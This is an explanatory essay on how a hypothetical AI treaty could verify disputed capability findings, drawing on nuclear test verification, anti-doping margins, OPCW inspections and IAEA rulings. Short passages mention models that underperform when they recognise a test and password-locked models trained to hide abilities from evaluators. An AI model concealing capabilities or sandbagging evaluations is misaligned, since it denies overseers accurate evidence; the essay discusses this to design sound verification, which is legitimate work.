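The two governments tried both approaches in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists attended an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and measured the yields. In his statement on the first (Reagan Library, 1988), Ronald Reagan said the experiment was meant to help the two sides agree on effective verification. In the September statement (Reagan Library, 1988), he called CORRTEX "our preferred method" and urged Moscow to accept its routine use.

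Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, using seismic waves and calibration curves they had derived beforehand. By the two formulas above, an explosion of that size at Semipalatinsk would look like one of about 360 kilotons in Nevada. Calibrating the Soviet site also allowed seismologists to re-examine old tests there. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned an argument that the Soviets would hardly have offered to allow the calibration if they had been cheating at the site.

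A new protocol allowed both seismic and on-site measurement, with seismic monitoring for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, before ratification, so the agreed method was never needed to settle a dispute over a Soviet test.

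No one ruled on the original accusation either, and people kept disagreeing about whether the on-site equipment had been necessary. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a ban, and that the real disagreement in Washington was over whether to limit testing at all. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned against testing, but the shifting standard of accuracy gives their argument some support.

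A and B could copy the calibration by having each institute run the same few reference models on its own fifty networks. If those models did much better on A's networks, A's were easier, and the institutes could estimate by how much. They should do this when the treaty takes effect, because once a model has been accused, each institute will know which correction it wants.

The comparison with nuclear tests is limited because an AI model has no true score that a better instrument could reveal. An explosion's yield doesn't depend on the seismometer, and chemical analysis of the debris can measure it to within about 10%. Reference models would make A's and B's results consistent, but both institutes could still be measuring the wrong thing.

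### Leaving room for error

Random measurement error remains after calibration, so the decision rule needs a margin. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the nuclear limit to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but act on one above 65. By that standard, it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. Washington and Moscow had made a separate allowance for tests that actually exceeded the limit. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

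A margin of the second kind is a *guard band*, an amount added to or taken from a threshold to allow for measurement error. Anti-doping laboratories use one for drugs that athletes may take up to a certain level. The World Anti-Doping Agency's rule is

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × u,

where u is the *standard uncertainty*, the typical size of the measurement error. The factor 1.645 means that if an athlete's true level is exactly at the threshold, the result will exceed the decision limit only 5% of the time, provided the errors follow a bell curve. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and the decision limit, after rounding up, is 1,200.

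Suppose a treaty set a threshold of 780 on the scale CAISI uses for overall ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on that scale, with a 95% margin of 28 points either way. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard uncertainties, so the standard uncertainty is u = 28 / 1.96 ≈ 14.3 points, and the guard band is 1.645 × 14.3 ≈ 23.5 points. A model has crossed the threshold if it scores above about 804 and has not crossed it if it scores below about 756. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result is therefore undecided, although its score is 20 points above the threshold.

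The treaty should say what happens next, and the obvious step is more testing. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, about 40% more tasks would bring the guard band down to 20 points, and the model would count as having crossed the threshold if its score stayed above 800. But the treaty must not let A repeat the test and report only the best result. If a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of a "crossed" result in each evaluation, it would get at least one in ten independent evaluations about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

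The drafters also have to decide whose uncertainty sets the margin. If each institute used its own, B could run a small, sloppy evaluation and get a wide undecided zone. The anti-doping rule avoids this by using the largest uncertainty that a laboratory is allowed to have, so every laboratory applies the same decision limit. An AI treaty could likewise exclude any finding with an uncertainty above, say, 15 points.

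The same reasoning applies to a success rate. With a limit of 10% and fifty attempts, a model exactly at the limit would succeed nine or more times in about 5.8% of evaluations, and ten or more times in about 2.5%. By a 5% standard, A's nine break-ins would fall one short of "crossed". One success or none would clear the model, and anything from two to nine (4% to 18%) would be undecided. With 500 attempts, as in the clause above, the undecided range would shrink to roughly 8% to 12%.

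### What the margin leaves out

The 28-point margin does not cover the choice of tests, which could move the score much further. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.2 times on the hacking puzzles. At 400 points for each tenfold change in the odds, those ratios equal gaps of about 70 and 286 points. Switching from one test to the other changes the gap by more than 200 points, about nine times the guard band, though gaps taken from average scores are only a rough guide to how the overall score would change.

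Like the wrong correction for Soviet rock, this error will not shrink with more attempts at the same tasks. The drafters could widen the guard band to include it. If the choice of tests typically moved a score by 100 points, the combined uncertainty would be √(14.3² + 100²) ≈ 101, and the guard band about 166. "Crossed" would then require more than 946 points and "not crossed" fewer than 614. The rule would account for the uncertainty but would settle very few cases.

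Alternatively, the treaty could name the tests, or name a pool of tests and a way of drawing from it. The choice of tests would then be part of the agreed limit, and B could not contest it afterwards. However, a model may do badly on the named tests and still have the ability that people fear, especially once developers know which tests count. States would have to revise the list regularly, and should probably do so on a fixed schedule so that nobody can change it to catch or spare a particular model.

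### Who has to prove what

An undecided result must still have a consequence, at least temporarily. B's model stays legal if A must prove it dangerous, but if B must prove it safe, the model is forbidden until B does.

Both rules lead to wrong rulings, and the size of the guard band determines how often. Take the threshold of 780 again, and assume for now that a model has a true score on the agreed tests. If the accuser bears the burden of proof, a model with a true score of 800 will exceed 804 in only about 40% of evaluations, so a forbidden model will stay available the other 60% of the time. If the developer bears the burden, a model with a true score of 760 will score below 756 only about 40% of the time, and B's company will lose a legal product the other 60%.

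Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous and wants tests strong enough to do so. A model that answers biology questions well might still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence of danger. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with the model's help, and working backwards to practical tests.

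Righetti also thinks that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. B's fifty failures can still prove little, because how much a failure shows depends on the test. If a model cannot do something much easier than the forbidden task, even with good tools and plenty of time, it probably cannot do the forbidden task. Easy tests are therefore useful for showing that a model lacks the ability, and hard, realistic tests for showing that a model has it. The treaty could use both, with the hard test only for models that pass the easy one.

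Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want to require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as Scholefield and colleagues report. Miotti and Wasil point out that other high-risk industries already work this way. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. They concede that this isn't possible in practice, and suggest that regulators may have to rely on broader assessments of whether the risk stays below a certain level.

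B may have no way to meet the burden that their position imposes. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A developer could instead submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk stays below a set limit. The institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, have published a sketch of a safety case for hacking risks. But for now, such a case may rest largely on evaluations showing that the model lacks the ability, so the parties would again be arguing about elicitation.

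The choice also depends on which mistake is worse. Let L be the harm from leaving a forbidden model available, C the harm from banning a legal one, and p the probability that the model is over the threshold. Banning it does less expected harm if

p > C / (C + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the body should ban a model that is more likely than not over the line. If L is nine times C, a 10% probability is enough. A score of 800 with an uncertainty of 14.3 implies a probability of about 92% that the true score is above 780, if no other evidence points either way. That satisfies "more likely than not" but fails the anti-doping rule, so the same evidence can lead to different rulings depending on the *standard of proof*, meaning how sure the body must be. The 1987 report called Soviet violations "likely", but the treaty had never specified whether that was enough. OPCW investigators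 use a standard of "reasonable grounds".

A and B will disagree about L and C, since A fears the attacks and B's company loses the sales. But open weights favour putting the burden of proof on the developer before release. A body can later lift a mistaken delay, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. After release, a ban achieves less, and it seems fairer to make the accuser prove its case. A treaty could therefore shift the burden to the accuser upon release.

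The burden of proof also affects how the parties behave during a dispute. If an undecided result leaves the model legal, B gains by withholding logs, limiting access and keeping the evaluation small. If it means a ban, B has a strong reason to give evaluators access, and A gains by finding fault with whatever B provides.

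## Opening a case and getting evidence both sides accept

With a written threshold, A can bring a complaint that a council could judge. But the only evidence so far comes from the two parties' own tests, and neither has much reason to trust the other's. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out steps and deadlines for getting better evidence when one state suspects another of cheating.

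### From complaint to report

A state can ask another directly to explain something suspicious, and the second state must answer within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt. The first state can also ask through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward the question and another 24 to pass on the reply. If the reply is inadequate, the council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information and report the facts. After 60 days without a resolution, or earlier in an urgent case, the complaining state can request a special session of all member states.

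Governments still use this procedure. By March 2026, several had asked Russia under Article IX about findings that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with the toxin epibatidine in Russian custody, as Ukraine (2026) told the council. The convention sets a deadline for answering, but it cannot ensure that the answer is useful. When 45 states asked in 2021 about an earlier poisoning of Navalny, Russia responded with questions of its own.

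Asking for clarification might achieve more in an AI case. A and B disagree partly about method, so B could answer much of the complaint by handing over its logs, its tools and the exact version of the model it tested. But A would still be relying on B's account. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, cautions that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

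A state can demand a *challenge inspection* without waiting for a clarification. The inspection can take place at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state must let the inspectors in. The council can stop it only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 of 41 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

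The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The convention's Verification Annex then allows it up to 108 hours to give them access to the site. They have 84 hours inside unless the state agrees to more. The state may protect secrets unrelated to the convention, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. That is reasonable in a chemical plant, but in an AI company it could keep inspectors from the evidence, which is on the computers.

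The inspectors' final report, which goes to every member state, contains the facts they found and their assessment of how well the accused state cooperated. The council then considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the inspection's cost.

### Why no state has demanded an inspection

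The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and, as far as public records show, no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, despite many suspected violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, and asks why the United States launched military strikes on Syria without first requesting an inspection.

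Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use their right to request an inspection when the suspect has a great power as its patron. The patron would struggle to find the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection, but it can protect the suspect when the council discusses the report, or punish the accuser.

There are probably other reasons too. An accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an informant or an intercepted message. The suspect may use the 108 hours to remove evidence, and an inspection that finds nothing would make it look innocent. The suspect can also demand an inspection in return.

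States also have less risky options. Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons, and in 2024 the OPCW called both sides' initial accusations "insufficiently substantiated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. Neither has demanded an inspection of the other's territory. Ukraine received three technical assistance visits from OPCW experts on its own territory (Ukraine, 2025), and in July 2025 it asked for a new independent mechanism to investigate. Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли* that Russia expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027 to look into its claims.

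Nobody has used the procedure, so nobody knows how well it would work against an unwilling state. Member states have repeatedly asked the OPCW's staff to prepare better for it (OPCW, 2025). But in November 2026 the organisation's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026).

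Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. That would suit a limit on training, but a model's new ability to break into networks can't be detected from a data centre's power use. A and B's treaty would therefore need a different trigger. For example, a case could open whenever an accredited institute reports a score above the decision limit.

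### How the OPCW protects a laboratory result

When inspectors take a chemical sample, the inspected state may keep part of it or take a duplicate for its own analysis. If samples leave the site, at least two laboratories must analyse them. The OPCW chooses these from a list of designated laboratories in different countries. If two of them find the same chemical, an accused state that disputes the finding has to explain how both made the same mistake.

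A laboratory stays on the list by passing regular *proficiency tests*. The organisers send each laboratory samples containing unnamed chemicals, which it has about two weeks to identify. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there, so it can't pass by reporting everything it suspects.

In a real case, the OPCW's own laboratory splits each sample and sends the portions out with a *blank* and a *control*. The blank is similar material without the chemical. If a laboratory reports the chemical in the blank, its equipment is probably contaminated. The control contains a known chemical, and if a laboratory misses it, its method isn't sensitive enough. Codes on the containers keep the analysts from knowing which is which.

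The *chain of custody* is a record of everyone who has held the sample since it was collected, backed by seals on the container. A gap in the record lets the accused state say that someone tampered with the evidence, which became an issue in the dispute over Syria.

### A retest for A and B

No treaty body has run a retest like this on an AI model, but most of these protections have a plausible counterpart.

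The testers need proof that they have the right model, rather than a chain of custody. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, stored in a file. A *hash function* turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file almost certainly changes the string. If B's company publishes the string when it releases the model, anyone can check a copy against it. The protocol would also have to specify the test settings, including any compression of the model.

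A company that keeps its weights private could give the testers a weaker model than the one its customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists confirming that the correct model is being tested among the main difficulties in testing another country's AI, along with keeping the test secure for both sides and making it effective. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests tapping a data centre's network traffic and having the operator commit to records that it cannot later change. Checkers would then examine a random sample of those records. If the company used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would catch at least one swap about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), provided each check can reliably detect a swap.

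The testing site has to keep B's weights from A and A's test networks from B. One option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. The general principle, as described in Lawfare, is that one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A simpler option is a building in a third country, guarded by both sides, with computers that have no outside connection.

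Limiting what leaves the building also protects the weights. Reporting only success or failure on each of 500 networks releases 500 bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, so even at one bit per weight it would fill 350 gigabytes, far too much to smuggle out through the results. B would still want to check that the successful attacks really worked, so its experts would have to read the logs on site.

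The test networks must stay secret before the test, or B's company could train its model to fail on them. Who writes them therefore matters. The Chinese scholar Dong argues for independent checks in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, but calls it naive to think that verification can remove politics completely, and gives the origins of test data as one reason. A and B could each write half the networks and deposit hashes of them before the test. Afterwards, each could inspect a random tenth of the other's networks and object if, for example, they were not well defended.

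The blank would be a run with all of A's tools but a small, weak model in place of B's. Any break-ins in that run would be due to the tools or the engineers who wrote them. The control would be a reference model that both states had already tested many times. In the invented results below, two teams follow the same protocol on the same 500 networks, and the limit is a 10% success rate.

| Model | Known success rate | Team 1 | Team 2 |
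|---|---|---|---|
| Blank (tools with a weak model) | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reference model | about 20% | 19% | 11% |
| B's model | in dispute | 14% | 7% |

Based on the last row alone, Team 1 would report "crossed" and Team 2 "not crossed", since the undecided range with 500 attempts is roughly 8% to 12%. But Team 2's 11% on the reference model is nine points too low, five times the typical sampling error of 1.8 points, so its testing probably failed to bring out the full capability of either model. The council should disregard Team 2's result or have it run the test again. At the maximum of $1,000 per attempt in the clause above, the whole exercise would cost no more than $3 million.

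Institutes could also take proficiency tests before any dispute arises. An organiser could train models to hide an ability unless the user enters a password, and give them to the institutes without the password. A good team should find the ability anyway. Some of the models should lack the ability, to catch teams that report abilities that aren't there.

The choice of the two teams depends on how many states join. In the arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, states inspected each other in 95% of bilateral agreements, while 47% of multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably have one team from each country. Rivals can find even voluntary testing hard to arrange. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test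 each other's public models.

### How a model differs from a chemical sample

If B's model is open-weight, A doesn't need B's permission to test it. Any number of institutes can download the same file, and B cannot tamper with the evidence before they examine it. This removes the problem of getting access, which is the hardest part of a chemical case.

A model kept inside a company's laboratory is harder to investigate than a chemical plant. Other states may not know that it exists, and they can test it only with the owner's help. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting developers through interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews, but note that states may find on-site inspections too intrusive. Chemicals often leave traces that survive a clean-up, but a company can delete a model, or replace it with a copy trained not to show the disputed ability, without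 leaving any physical trace. The company would therefore have to commit to a hash of the model and to usage records before anyone accused it.

Sharing the test can also be dangerous. A laboratory can announce that it found sarin without helping anyone make it. But a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain some of the instructions for building one, and a realistic hacking test may reveal software flaws that B's intelligence service could use. A and B could reduce the hacking risk by using only flaws that software makers have already fixed. For biology, they might have to rely on easier substitute questions, which provide less evidence about the forbidden ability.

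Unlike a chemical sample, a model may also perform below its ability if it recognises a test. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want verified, and calls for evidence from inside models as well. That objection mainly affects findings that a model lacks an ability.

### What states could use now

On 24 November 2026, scholars from the United States, China and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks at how to turn general goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For A and B, these could mean inspectors who watch the retest, a mathematical proof that the agreed code ran on the agreed model, and hardware that records what ran. The proof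 would protect secrets best, because it could replace inspecting the weights.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop such tools together in a way both trust. Joint development matters because B has little reason to accept a secure chip that A designed alone. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and engagement with governments and industry. Their paper is meant to support dialogue, and a retest would need much more detailed rules.

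In a 2024 survey, Scher and Thiergart were similarly cautious about timing. They judged that most of the methods they covered needed years of development, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 survey from Oxford, was more hopeful that states could verify compliance with rules about data centres within a few years, by running private computations in a data centre that both sides had checked. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from a group that builds such tools, includes checking that a running model is the one that passed its tests. But the tools were not ready to deploy as of 1 December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a round-up by David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise.

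An open-weight model is the realistic place to start. Two teams could retest one now using hashes, disconnected computers and a reference model. Retesting a secret model would require guards and inspectors, because the technology can't yet provide the protection needed.

### Pausing the model during the case

Article IX gives nobody the power to stop the suspected activity while a case is under way. The council can recommend measures during the clarification stage. It can act to restore compliance after reviewing an inspection report, but that could be too late for an AI model.

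A complaint procedure like the OPCW's could be too slow when a model's weights are published soon after its release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, 11 days after releasing the model, according to Just Security. If a state had complained through a council like the OPCW's on the day of the release, it might not have received a reply until 28 July, when anyone could already have downloaded the model. A challenge inspection can take about eight and a half days from notice to the end of the visit, and the final report may come 30 days after that.

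A 39-day pause would be expensive for B's company. If its model would stay competitive for six months, the company would lose about a fifth of that time, and customers might not return. Without a pause, A's networks would be exposed to attack for those 39 days.

The rule for a ban, p > C / (C + L), also works for a pause, with C now the daily cost of pausing a legal model and L the daily harm from leaving a forbidden one in use. A longer case increases both in proportion, so it doesn't change whether to pause, as long as harm and cost build up evenly. But nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a treaty should be much quicker to hold back weights than to shut down a service that the company can switch off later. During the case, the company could keep the service running with its hacking safeguards on, or limit it to approved customers.

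B's government is the most obvious authority to order a pause. The United States already uses export controls to decide which American models the public can use and which are limited to approved users, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, and China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. Both governments could probably enforce a pause, but both would be reluctant to stop their own company at a rival's request. The International Court of Justice can order binding *provisional measures* to prevent irreparable harm, but only if it appears to have jurisdiction over the case.

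The treaty could instead impose a short pause automatically when an accredited institute reports a score above the decision limit, and let the council vote to lift it. A would then be tempted to file complaints against B's best models just before their release. Requiring A to pay compensation for abusive complaints would discourage this, and so would B's ability to file similar complaints against A's models.

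Whichever rule applies, one side gains from a slow retest, so the treaty could end the pause if A misses a deadline and extend it if B does.

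## How the IAEA Board of Governors decides a contested case

Even if a retest were flawless, A and B would still need someone to rule on the report. The IAEA's Board of Governors has ruled on nuclear inspectors' reports since 1991. It has found six countries in non-compliance, one of them twice. In two of the hardest cases, it ruled mainly on the country's failure to cooperate with inspectors, which is easier to establish than a secret weapons programme.

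### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons sign a *safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA's founding treaty, known as the Statute, covers violations in a single paragraph, Article XII.C:

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
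2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the country to remedy any non-compliance that it finds.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

If the country still doesn't comply, the Board can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment. These are mild penalties for a country that has been buying centrifuges on the black market. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and it may choose to do neither.

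People use their judgement at every step of a case, although the Statute makes each step sound automatic. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) describes this in a history of the first eight cases. An inspector who finds something odd may raise it first with the plant's operator. If that fails, officials take it up with the government. The head of the safeguards department decides whether to refer the matter to the Director General, who may negotiate for months before writing to the Board.

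Safeguards agreements also give the Board more discretion than the Statute does. Under Article 19 of the standard agreement, the Board *may* report a country if the agency is "not able to verify" that all the nuclear material it should be monitoring there has stayed out of weapons. The Board therefore doesn't have to show that anyone diverted material, only that inspectors cannot rule it out. It must give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

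A finding needs a simple majority of the governors "present and voting", which the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* define as those who vote yes or no. Abstentions don't affect the result, so if three governors vote no and the rest of a full Board abstains, four yes votes are enough. A tie defeats the proposal. A quorum is two-thirds of the governors, or 24 of 35. No country has a veto, and an accused country with a seat can vote on its own case, as Iraq did in 1991. The governors prefer consensus, though, and usually vote only when they can't reach it.

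### A word without a definition

States have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means. The Statute does not define it, and when Findlay wrote, neither the Board nor the agency's annual General Conference had tried to. The agency's glossary calls it a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement", which is circular. So when the Board decides whether a country is non-compliant, it also has to decide what the term covers.

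| Country | Date of finding | For / against / abstaining | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | 31 / 1 / 3 | Undeclared nuclear material and activities |
| Romania | June 1992 | No vote | Undeclared separation of 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 |
| North Korea | April 1993 | 28 / 2 / 4 | Refusal of access after a contradictory measurement |
| Libya | March 2004 | No vote | Undeclared enrichment programme, which Libya gave up |
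| Iran | September 2005 | 22 / 1 / 12 | Many failures to report material and activities |
| Syria | June 2011 | 17 / 6 / 11 | Undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 |
| Iran | June 2025 | 19 / 3 / 11 | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material |

Support fell from one vote to the next across the four contested votes up to 2011. Findlay takes this as stark evidence that the Board was becoming more political. Four votes in 20 years are weak evidence, and the later cases were less clear-cut than Iraq's. By the time the Board ruled on Iraq, the country had lost a war and the Security Council had already ordered it to give up its weapons programmes.

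The Board made no finding against two other countries that did undeclared nuclear work. In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that scientists at a research institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion and of plutonium separation experiments. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, called South Korea's failure to report the work "a matter of serious concern". The Board passed no resolution, but its chair agreed with ElBaradei on its behalf, while noting that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued.

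Egypt's case began when agency staff read about undeclared nuclear work, some of it 15 to 40 years old, in published scientific papers. In February 2005 ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, reported "repeated failures" to declare material and facilities. The Board again passed no resolution.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department during both cases, called both outcomes unfortunate precedents in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) and suspected that politics had influenced the South Korean one. South Korea had refused inspectors' requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. It also lobbied in Washington, where some officials did not want the Board to treat an ally the way it treated Iran.

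Romania's case makes the inconsistency look worse. Its 100 milligrams of plutonium dated from Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship, and the government that replaced him reported the violation and asked for an inspection. The Board recorded non-compliance and informed the Security Council, although the quantity was tiny and the new government cooperated extremely well. That government didn't object because, according to ElBaradei, it wanted to discredit the old one.

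The Board's defenders argue that it has to weigh how serious a breach was and how the country behaved afterwards. A laboratory experiment with a fifth of a gram of uranium is not a bomb programme, and countries will be slower to confess if they expect to be put in the same category as Iraq. ElBaradei thought the South Korean case vindicated this approach. Findlay also wants the Board to keep its flexibility, because he expects even a careful definition of non-compliance to be hard to apply in ambiguous cases. Goldschmidt wants a clearer definition, partly because he favours standing Security Council resolutions that would apply to any country in non-compliance, and the definition matters more when penalties are more automatic.

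The seriousness of a violation and the state's cooperation are good reasons to soften the consequences, but weaker reasons to withhold a finding of noncompliance, because the Board already had a way to make the finding without seeking penalties. It reported both Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes", which signalled that it didn't want the council to act. It could have done the same with South Korea and Egypt.

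An AI council would probably see many small breaches, such as when a model slightly exceeds a limit and its developer withdraws it within a week. The treaty should let the council issue a mild ruling in such cases. Otherwise, the council may treat small breaches as scandals unless the developer's government has powerful allies, and ignore them if it does.

### North Korea: a contradiction, then a refusal

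The North Korean case, like the dispute between A and B, began with a measurement that contradicted a government's account. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared its nuclear holdings that May, and inspectors arrived three weeks later.

When the agency analysed the plutonium North Korea had declared, the dates did not match the declaration. North Korea had apparently *reprocessed* used reactor fuel (chemically separated plutonium from it) at least once before the occasion it admitted to.

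Findlay reports that the first measured difference was 60 grams, and the agency did not technically count anything below 100 grams as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought they should tell the Director General anyway, because he strongly suspected there was more undeclared material and because North Korea had been evasive. The staff debated this at length before doing so.

A rigid decision rule might have ended the case there. An AI treaty needs a fixed margin for deciding that a model has crossed a limit. But its inspectors should be free to follow up a result inside the margin, especially if something else looks wrong.

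The agency next wanted to see two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected of holding undeclared reprocessing waste. Hans Blix, then Director General, first asked for "visits", a word chosen to sound harmless. He then asked for a *special inspection*, which goes beyond routine inspections, and North Korea refused.

On 22 February 1993 the Board held a closed meeting and looked at American satellite images that showed a trench running from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. No government had shared intelligence with the Board in this way before. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. A few days later the Board unanimously declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", though it did not yet accuse North Korea of non-compliance.

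North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against. The governors relied on Article 19 as well as Article XII.C, so they didn't have to settle how much plutonium North Korea had made or what the plutonium was for.

North Korea did not open the sites after the ruling. The Security Council did not pass a resolution until 11 May, and because China opposed anything stronger, the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply. In 1994 North Korea unloaded large amounts of fuel from its reactor, which made its past activity harder to check. The Board suspended non-medical technical help to North Korea on 10 June, and North Korea left the agency three days later. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

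### Iran's first finding

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. By November 2003 ElBaradei had reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and breached its safeguards agreement.

ElBaradei avoided the word "non-compliance", which the United States wanted to use to refer Iran to the Security Council. He said he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. His lawyers had advised that the choice of word was his. Critics accused him of letting politics into a technical report. Findlay thinks the agency's staff were right to leave the word to the Board, provided they reported the facts accurately.

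The Board then put off a finding for almost two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran and a deal seemed possible. In August 2005 a new Iranian government resumed converting uranium, and the talks collapsed. On 24 September the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance. Most of the facts behind the finding were old, and the inspectors' latest report contained no dramatic new evidence. The timing depended largely on diplomacy.

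The vote was 22 to 1, and Russia and China were among the 12 countries that abstained (Iran Watch, *IAEA*, 2005). Both voted in favour the following February, when the Board decided by 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council (Iran Watch, 2006). The council imposed sanctions that December.

### Iran again, 2025–26

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States later left the agreement. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and from 2019 they pressed Iran to explain them.

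Rafael Grossi, the Director General, reported the results to the Board before its June 2025 meeting. The inspectors had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. They believed the sites had belonged to an organised, undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. They also concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018, and then moved it.

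The agency could not establish where the nuclear material from Iran's undeclared sites had gone. Iran might have used it up, mixed it with declared stocks, or kept it hidden. Some uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000 was also unaccounted for. Grossi could therefore give no assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. He told the governors that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and had "sought to sanitize the locations", according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*. Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

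On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. In the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the governors based the finding on Iran's many failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities. They also found, under Article 19, that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a bomb. They expressed concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium but did not base the finding on it.

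They also postponed the report to the Security Council, although under Article XII.C the Board "shall" make one.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined before the attacks ended on 24 June. A Board finding does not authorise the use of force. Rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating when the governors voted, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the vote led to the attack.

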